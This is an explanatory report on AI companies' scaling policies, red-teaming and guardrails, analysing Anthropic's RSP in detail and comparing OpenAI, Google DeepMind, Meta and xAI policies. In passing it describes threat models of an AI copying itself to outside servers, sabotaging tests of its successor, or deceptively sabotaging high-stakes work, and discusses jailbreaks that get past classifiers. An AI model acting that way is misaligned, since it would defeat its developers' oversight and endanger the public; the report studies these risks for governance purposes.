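# Responsible scaling policies, red-teaming and guardrails: what the terms mean and how to check what stands behind them

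## What the three terms refer to, and when a statement is a commitment

AI companies use the terms "responsible scaling policy", "red-teaming" and "guardrail" to describe how they keep their most powerful systems from doing serious harm. A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published rules on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Red-teaming is an organised attack on one's own system, by people or machines, to find its faults before someone else does. A guardrail, in the technical sense, is a measure that limits a running system's inputs, outputs or actions. The same terms also appear in statements that contain no commitment, so a reader needs a way to test for one as well as definitions of the terms.

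### Frontier models and the harms at issue

The policies mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list gives an idea of who builds frontier models or hopes to. Sixteen companies had agreed at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 to publish a policy, and four more joined them later. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax were among the signatories that had published nothing by late 2025, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models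 six to twelve months behind them, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set the threshold for the harms in question at thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. A disaster of that size could happen in four main ways. A model could help people with little training make a biological or chemical weapon by supplying the expertise they lack. It could automate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An AI system could act against its developer, for instance by copying itself to outside servers or sabotaging the tests of its successor. And AI could speed up AI research so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

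METR found that most of the policies cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Fewer companies cover systems that act against their developers, a risk that Google DeepMind lists as "misalignment" and xAI as "loss of control". A few companies list entirely different risks. Cohere, for example, includes insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs.

### Scaling policies

The idea of a scaling policy comes from METR, which METR's own news page shows under the name ARC Evals until December 2023. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a page of September 2023, such a policy specifies two things. One is the level of AI capability that a developer is "prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures". The other is the set of conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models, or making them more capable, until those measures improve.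 "Scaling" here means more than building bigger models. Better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) count too. METR asked for five components:

- Limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be.
- Protections: which of the present protective measures are necessary to contain catastrophic risk.
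- Evaluation: the procedures for promptly catching early warning signs that a model is nearing the limits.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly, and to handle any dangerous model with enough caution in the meantime.
- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it keeps its promises, how others can verify this and criticise the policy, and how it avoids rushed or opaque changes to the text.

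METR used biological weapons as an example. Suppose a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through detailed laboratory protocols. The developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, whether through monitoring, restrictions on use or training the model to refuse. It would also need security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

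METR hoped this arrangement would suit both people who fear AI and people who think the fear is premature, since development would halt only where tests found danger. The arrangement therefore depends on the tests, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. METR allowed that in some scenarios a developer that had exhausted other means of stopping reckless rivals might keep scaling, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

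Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page came out. Anthropic wrote that it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and thanked ARC Evals for advice. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

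METR used "RSP" for any developer's document of this kind, but the name is now also the title of Anthropic's policy. It is therefore clearer to write "scaling policy" for the whole class and keep "RSP" for Anthropic's. Some scaling policies lack elements that METR asked for at the start. Of the twelve it compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds (described levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are due) and eight gave conditions for halting development.

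### Red-teaming

Red-teaming began in the military and spread to computer security, then to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. According to The CyberWire, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against its Multics operating system, and his 1972 report described a method that penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission) still rely on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP (2026).

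In AI, red-teaming often targets a model's behaviour. Testers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent; a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Practitioners disagree about what else the term covers. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, a tester at an outsourcing firm described simulating hackers to find security bugs, while a risk manager compared the job to content moderation. Microsoft's testers, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describe emulating real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond scoring a model on a benchmark. Majumdar and colleagues would also have red teams question a project's assumptions before anyone builds anything. A company that reports "red-teaming" without giving details could mean any of these.

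### Guardrails

"Guardrail" is looser still. People use it for at least four things:

- software filters, often classifiers, which are models that score a text or action for a given kind of harm so that the system can block it or pass it on for review;
- refusals that a developer trains into the model itself;
- contract terms, such as the usage policy a customer accepts;
- laws, especially in political argument, where the word is itself a matter of dispute.

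Anthropic listed filters, trained refusals and a use policy among the measures for its 2023 models, and in the same document called its whole scheme of safety levels a set of "safety guardrails". Contract terms such as the use policy change often. Anthropic's revised usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, restricts weapons development and unauthorised surveillance, among other things, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026).

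These measures fail in different ways. A clever prompt can get past a filter or a refusal. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and try to train the refusals away. A contract term only gives the company grounds to act after misuse, if it notices. A law depends on an authority to enforce it. It therefore helps to reserve "guardrail" for technical limits on a deployed system's inputs, outputs or actions, and to use "safeguard" for the wider group of measures, which includes security against theft.

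### How the three fit together

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. A scaling policy sets out when those safeguards are due. One row of a table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, links a capability threshold to safeguards and tests of those safeguards. The threshold is a model's ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A developer tests for that ability with a capability evaluation. For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, with exemptions for trusted users. Red-teaming and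 bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, then test whether the classifiers hold.

A capability evaluation and a red-team exercise may both consist of experts typing questions about pathogens into a model, but the evaluation measures what the model can do, while the red-team exercise tests whether its safeguards can be bypassed. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but have a filter that nobody has managed to bypass, or it may have a weak filter but no dangerous knowledge.

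Policies, red-teaming and guardrails are each weak alone. A red team may find a flaw that no rule requires anyone to fix, and nobody knows how strong a guardrail is if no one has attacked it. A company's policy can also commit it to red-teaming without committing it to any result. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels might require showing that red-teaming could not bring out catastrophic risks, rather than "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

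### Six questions for any safety statement

A commitment is a statement that an identifiable party will do a stated thing under stated conditions, so that someone could show whether the party failed to do it. This report uses six questions of its own, listed below, to judge whether a statement qualifies. They overlap with METR's five components but have no official standing, and they can be applied to a single sentence or a whole policy.

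1. Who is bound? It should be a party that one could name in a complaint. In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic sets out recommendations for the whole industry and adds that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally, so a reader should not count those as promises.
2. What triggers the duty? A release, a test score or a date will do, as long as an outsider could tell that it had arrived.
3. What must that party do? "Test" is an activity, and "test until two successive attempts find nothing" is a standard.
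4. By when? On its page of policy updates Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval had run out. The lapse was trivial, but it was possible to establish because the interval was a number.
5. Who checks? Often the company does. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an update to the International AI Safety Report, gives as a key finding that the companies' commitments are difficult to verify from outside.
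6. What follows on failure? Law can supply an answer where a company has given none. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, obliges large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It is still hard to breach a framework whose sentences are vague.

Here are two invented statements. The first is a familiar kind: "We red-team our models and have strong guardrails." The second is a promise: "Example Labs will not release a new model to the public until Outside Tester Ltd has spent 300 hours attacking its biological-weapons filter and has published a report that it found no universal jailbreak. Testing will start at least 30 days before the planned release. If Example Labs releases the model without that report, any business customer may cancel its contract without charge."

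| Question | "We red-team our models and have strong guardrails" | The Example Labs promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | "We", presumably the company | Example Labs |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing; the sentence describes the present | The planned public release of a new model |
| What must that party do? | No amount, target or standard | Hold the model back until 300 hours of outside attack have turned up no universal jailbreak |
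| By when? | No date | Before release, with testing under way 30 days ahead |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Outside Tester Ltd, in a published report |
| What follows on failure? | Nothing | Customers may leave without charge |

The vague sentence may well be true, and the company behind it may do excellent work. But the sentence would also be true if one engineer had spent an afternoon typing offensive questions into a model with a profanity filter, so hardly any discovery could show it to be false.

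The public could see if Example Labs broke its promise, but that does not make the promise a good one. Three hundred hours of testing may be too few, the tester may depend on the company for its income, and the text does not cover use of the model inside the company before release. Even a promise to test for ten minutes could pass all six questions, because they only check whether a failure would be visible. Whether the promised measure is enough is a separate, technical question.

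Real statements tend to fall in between. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal that Anthropic set itself in February 2026. By 1 January 2027, it would have an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The party, the task and the date are clear, and the date serves as the trigger. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Under the terms of the goal, the check was a report by Anthropic itself. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and undertakes only to grade its progress on them openly, so the consequence of missing the date would have been Anthropic publicly giving itself a poor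 grade.

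## Reading a scaling policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is a good text for practising how to tell goals from commitments. Its 21 pages mix binding sentences, company plans and advice to other developers, sometimes in a single table cell. It was the fifth version in under five months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, still treats it as the policy in force, but readers can check the list of versions on Anthropic's website for a newer one before relying on a clause. For several versions, Anthropic also posts a redline, a copy marked to show the changes.

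A reader of any company's scaling policy needs to find out which harms it covers, what the thresholds are, which safeguards are due at each threshold, when tests take place, who decides, what exceptions exist, and what the company publishes.

### Harms and thresholds

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Unlike version 1.0, version 3.4 of the RSP gives no figure for deaths or damage. Anthropic says in a footnote that it covers legal definitions, such as the one in California's Senate Bill 53, in separate compliance documents, so those are the place to check its obligations under that law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

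The core of the RSP is a table with four capability thresholds:

- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- Novel chemical or biological weapons: a model can stand in for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity now keeps well-funded teams from developing new weapons.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and the systems are autonomous and deceptive enough that sabotage with irreversible effects is plausible.
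- Automated research and development: AI systems can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

The table in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks. The company's periodic Risk Reports must cover the table's four threats "at a minimum", so they may also discuss cyberattacks, but the table doesn't require it. A reader worried about attacks on power grids will find a cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's policy but not in Anthropic's.

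The thresholds also differ in precision, and most of the precision is in the footnotes. For novel weapons, Anthropic specifies events at least as bad as COVID-19, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and specialists who number in the hundreds. It measures the help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the one before, many small steps could add up to a large danger without any single step counting as significant. The row on non-novel weapons has no such footnotes, and Anthropic does not define "significantly help" there or state what it compares the help with.

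Automated research has the most elaborate definition. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
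- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself to meet the threshold, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. AI could therefore be doing a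 large share of the research while Anthropic correctly reports that the threshold is unmet.

The words "or expect" let the company act on a forecast. Zinner reports that Anthropic used them in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

### The row on non-novel weapons

Each threshold has two columns beside it, one for Anthropic's own plan and one for what the company calls "ambitious industry-wide recommendations".

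For non-novel weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the third of its numbered sets of safeguards. These include the classifiers, exemptions, red-teaming and bug bounties described earlier, as well as threat intelligence and "a number of noteworthy security controls". The row does not specify those controls, so readers need other documents to check them.

The recommendation beside it is instead that a frontier developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expects that the developer would need to restrict what the model does, or detect misuse quickly and act on it, and to show that these measures are hard to get around reliably. The developer would also need to take precautions against opportunistic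 theft, such as central control of software updates.

Earlier versions of the RSP listed the controls required for future, more capable models. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to define the argument a developer should be able to make. A list written in 2023 could oblige a company to maintain an outdated defence, and the new approach avoids this. But experts can disagree much more easily about whether an argument is strong than about whether a control is in place. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers' arguments are good enough.

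Anthropic links the two columns by predicting that it will continuously meet the industry criteria for non-novel weapons. It does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

Suppose Anthropic replaced its classifiers with weaker ones. That looks like a breach of the company column, where Anthropic writes that specifics may change but that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". In a footnote, however, Anthropic describes the column as an overview of commitments made in other sections and in associated documents. The relevant passage in the body of the policy is looser. After describing a safeguard in a Risk Report, Anthropic will either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, usually in a later report. It adds that it should make "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. On this reading, Anthropic could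 weaken a classifier, report the change months later and still comply, provided it had made that attempt. The strict reading fits the row better, but the loose one fits the footnote. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decides between them, as the role includes judgment calls on what the policy means.

### Which sentences bind

Reading a policy is mostly a matter of sorting its verbs by whether they bind the company. As with the commitments discussed earlier, a verb binds Anthropic if someone could show that the company had failed to do what the verb describes. Anthropic calls the whole RSP voluntary.

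| Wording in version 3.4 | Where Anthropic uses it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| "We will", with a number or date | Publishing a Risk Report every three to six months | Fully; anyone with a calendar can check |
| "We will", with a judgment inside | Publishing an extra analysis when a new public model is "significantly more capable" | Once Anthropic has made the judgment |
| "We will strive", "we will work toward" | Seeking outside review of every Risk Report | Barely; only a complete lack of effort would break it |
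| "We expect to" | Meeting the industry criteria on non-novel weapons | Not at all; it is a forecast |
| "Not hard commitments" | Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic must grade itself in public, but may change the goal |
| "A frontier developer should" | The industry-wide recommendations | Not by itself; Appendix A applies them to Anthropic in certain scenarios |

The firmest commitments in Anthropic's RSP concern procedure. Anthropic will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, publish any new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect, and give staff more than one person to report breaches to. It will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find Anthropic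 fully compliant without judging whether its models are safe. If a reported breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify its board and "may" tell the public.

Even a commitment worded with "will" can depend on less firm plans. In the row on automated research, Anthropic writes that it will "resource and complete" ambitious projects in security research, which are detailed in the Roadmap. One of them is a prototype of working under extreme security. Anthropic first planned to finish an inventory of components for this project by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on another security goal. In October it judged the project broadly achieved, though it had prioritized other work over the physical security controls in the original description.

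Another Roadmap goal included a regular check of training data against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public account of how its models should behave. Anthropic tried the check, found that it caught nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It then retired the whole goal in October. Stopping may well have been sensible, since a check that finds nothing new takes staff time away from other work. Anthropic limits such changes only by undertaking to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

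Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the exact wording deserves this much attention. He expects the policy to influence Anthropic's choices somewhat, but regards flexibility as its fundamental design principle. That is a fair description of the safeguards, but it fits the procedures less well. The procedures are useful to outsiders because they produce dated documents that anyone can compare with what Anthropic did.

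### Timing, decisions and publication

Version 3.4 sets intervals for reports but not for tests. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a date at most 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

The rule for internal models is narrower. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models it has already covered. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before anyone outside reads about it, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. The rule doesn't cover weapons risks, so if an internal model could provide far more information about pathogens than its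 predecessors but was no more autonomous, Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis until it released the model.

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company, but don't normally need approval from either. Both must approve the report, however, if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway. That argument is about marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds given what others' models already pose. The approval requirement is one of the better safeguards in the text, because a company under commercial pressure may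 find this reasoning too convincing. The requirement depends on someone inside Anthropic acknowledging that the argument played a major role.

The public version of a Risk Report may leave out trade secrets, dangerous details and private or legally restricted information. Anthropic must disclose that it made each cut and aims to justify each one briefly. An outside reviewer must see a fuller version if the cuts would prevent an outside researcher from judging the overall risk and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic is working toward external review in other cases and already allows some. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models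 of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The definition of "highly capable" has a gap because it covers only models, while Anthropic can also meet the automated-research threshold through the pace of its progress. In November it declared the threshold met based on pace and expectation, but recorded in its newest system card (the report published with a model) that the model did not meet it, according to Zinner. One reading is that the next Risk Report must now have outside review if the cuts are large. Another is that the rule does not apply until a model crosses the threshold. In the table's company column, Anthropic plans outside review at this threshold without requiring either large cuts or a highly capable model.

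### Appendix A and the competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 has no such unconditional rule. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. What remains of the duty to hold back is in Appendix A, where it depends on what competitors do:

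- Anthropic in the lead. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Competitors with strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and delay until it can.
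- General upleveling. A competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

Both duties to delay apply only to highly capable models, so crossing a weapons threshold alone never triggers either one. Neither duty applies if Anthropic and one rival are both close to a highly capable model and the rival's safeguards are poor, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. For cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If the leading American companies are a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, a close race in which neither duty applies is probably the usual situation.

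Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before a duty to delay applies, so without that evidence it is free to continue. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgment.

One of Calvin's complaints, as thezvi relays them, is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written from inside Anthropic, anticipates this complaint by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a good answer to anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable. But under the old text, Anthropic would have had to rewrite a rule publicly to escape it, whereas the duties in Appendix A lapse whenever their conditions aren't met, possibly without anyone outside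 the company noticing.

Anthropic can hold back when no clause requires it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 the company adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, and delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. These steps are evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but it could shorten the wait to a day without violating version 3.4.

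### Four other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have policies with similar parts. The table below compares version 3.4 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. The dates matter because any of these companies can replace its policy. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

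| Policy | Thresholds | What crossing one triggers | Internal use | Duty to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two for weapons, one for misaligned systems, one for automated research | The company's own plans, beside stricter advice to the industry | Covered where a model adds large risks from misalignment or automated research | Delay, in two of Appendix A's scenarios | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk is central |
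| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Covers major agents used only inside the company | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment | Security measures and a safety case | Covers large-scale internal use at advanced levels of AI research | Release waits for an approved safety case | Corporate governance bodies |
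| Meta, February 2025 | High and Critical, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | High: no release until mitigations lower the risk. Critical: development stops | Limits on which staff have access | Yes, at Critical | Senior leadership |
| xAI, August 2025 | Maximum scores on tests of harmful answers and of dishonesty | Safeguards that bring the score under the limit | The limits apply to deployment | None fixed; xAI may shut a system down in an emergency | Designated "risk owners" |

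The same word can mean different things in two policies. OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. Meta rates a model by how much it helps someone carry out a particular catastrophic scenario. The model is High if it provides significant uplift, and Critical only if it would uniquely enable the scenario. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario and so is not Critical.

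Of the rules in the table, OpenAI's and Meta's rules for Critical models most plainly require the developer to stop, since neither depends on who is in the lead. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic also allows for careless competitors, but its duty to delay applies only under certain conditions, whereas OpenAI's applies unless the company relaxes it. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to check from outside because the company must announce that it is relaxing the rule.

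xAI's limits work differently again. The company measures how often a system gives a harmful answer with its safeguards in place, where the other four start mainly from what a model is able to do. A very dangerous model with a good filter could pass xAI's test, and would be as dangerous as ever to anyone who obtained the weights and removed the filter.

In the wider field, as METR's *Common Elements* survey showed, some policies lack even capability thresholds or conditions for halting development.

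### The dispute over numerical limits

None of the five policies in the table sets a probability of catastrophe at which the company must stop. Siméon Campos objected to this within weeks of the first RSP, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Established risk management begins by deciding what probability and severity of harm are acceptable, and he argued that the new policies had skipped this step and relied on vague descriptions of danger. In 2024 Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. They also called for risk thresholds that others could verify, informed by the risk levels society tolerates in other industries.

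To illustrate such a limit with invented numbers, suppose a company will accept at most one additional mass-casualty attack per thousand years because of its model. It estimates that ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, that 1% would succeed without the model and 3% with its full help, and that one group in ten can get past the safeguards. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. That is twenty times the limit, so the company must not release the model. Under a rule about becoming "significantly more likely" to cause harm, the company could argue that an extra 0.02 attacks a year is insignificant.

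The calculation also illustrates the reply, because nobody knows whether ten groups try each year or one, and estimates of the other inputs would be almost as shaky. If only one group tries each year and one in a hundred gets past the safeguards, the result falls to one attack in five thousand years, and the company would be allowed to release its model. A company that wanted to do so could choose estimates low enough to permit it, and the final figure would look more scientific than it was.

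In its first RSP, Anthropic required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous level of capability. In 2024 it acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, and it dropped the figure. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic still writes that it cannot specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

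This is a strong reply to anyone who wants precise estimates, but it answers Campos less well. Estimating a risk is a scientific problem, but a company can decide the largest risk it would accept before the science is ready. If the estimate ranged from one attack in fifty years to one in five thousand, that uncertainty would count against release under a cautious rule.

Companies also already judge likelihood in words. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists claims that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from another is "low". The RSP also requires Anthropic to explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks it has identified. Anyone who reaches such a conclusion has at least a rough idea of how much risk is too much, and publishing that idea would let others challenge it.

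Current policies do contain other kinds of numbers. OpenAI quantifies severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's limits include a test score, which requires answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the rate of progress measures capability, and whether a model has reached it can be disputed. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, as Zinner reports. A numerical limit on risk would not end such disputes either, but a company would then have to explain publicly why its estimate was within the limit.

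## Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold

The thresholds in scaling policies describe things nobody can safely test, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. A developer has to test something less dangerous and argue from the result to the real case. Anthropic set out the steps of that argument in version 2.2 of its RSP, which applied from May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. OpenAI's published tests follow a similar pattern. Biology is a good example because both companies raised their safeguards in 2025 in response to biological risks.

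### From a described harm to a set of tests

The first step is a threat model, an account of who might attack, by what route, which steps currently stop them and how much harm would follow. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had found the most likely and most serious threats, and that no threat it left untested carried a substantial share of the risk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that experts told the company that making a biological weapon takes long processes that require knowledge and skill and often fail. A model would therefore be dangerous mainly if it could help someone repeatedly over a long period, and whether it will give the formula of a well-known nerve agent matters much less.

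The developer then turns the difficult stages into tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, describes the tests for biology. Contractors drafted plans for acquiring a weapon, with and without the models' help. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models over three days. The models also worked through long virology tasks with software tools and answered sets of questions about viruses, laboratory protocols and weapons. The threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no tests of its own on those and relied on government partners.

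### Elicitation, baselines and a margin

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It matters because an attacker may have months to find good prompts, or may steal the weights and retrain the model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and so to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse. Developers call these "helpful-only" models. For Opus 4, Anthropic's testers also gave the models tools, studied their failures and rewrote the prompts. They tested several snapshots from different points in training and, to be cautious, included all their scores in the report for the company's leaders.

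How a test is set up can greatly change a model's score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, before its release in July 2025. Partway through, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was then using fell below those of o3, an earlier model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Those scores alone would have made the agent look less capable than o3. OpenAI treats all its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

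A score also needs a baseline, such as the performance of human experts. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Their median score was 42%, and every model scored lower. On a separate set of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. Both tests concern practical laboratory problems, so if a developer published only one result, the public's impression could depend heavily on which one it chose.

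The other kind of baseline is what people achieve without the model. Evaluators need it to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task. In Anthropic's plan-writing trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and its plans scored 25% on average. A group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

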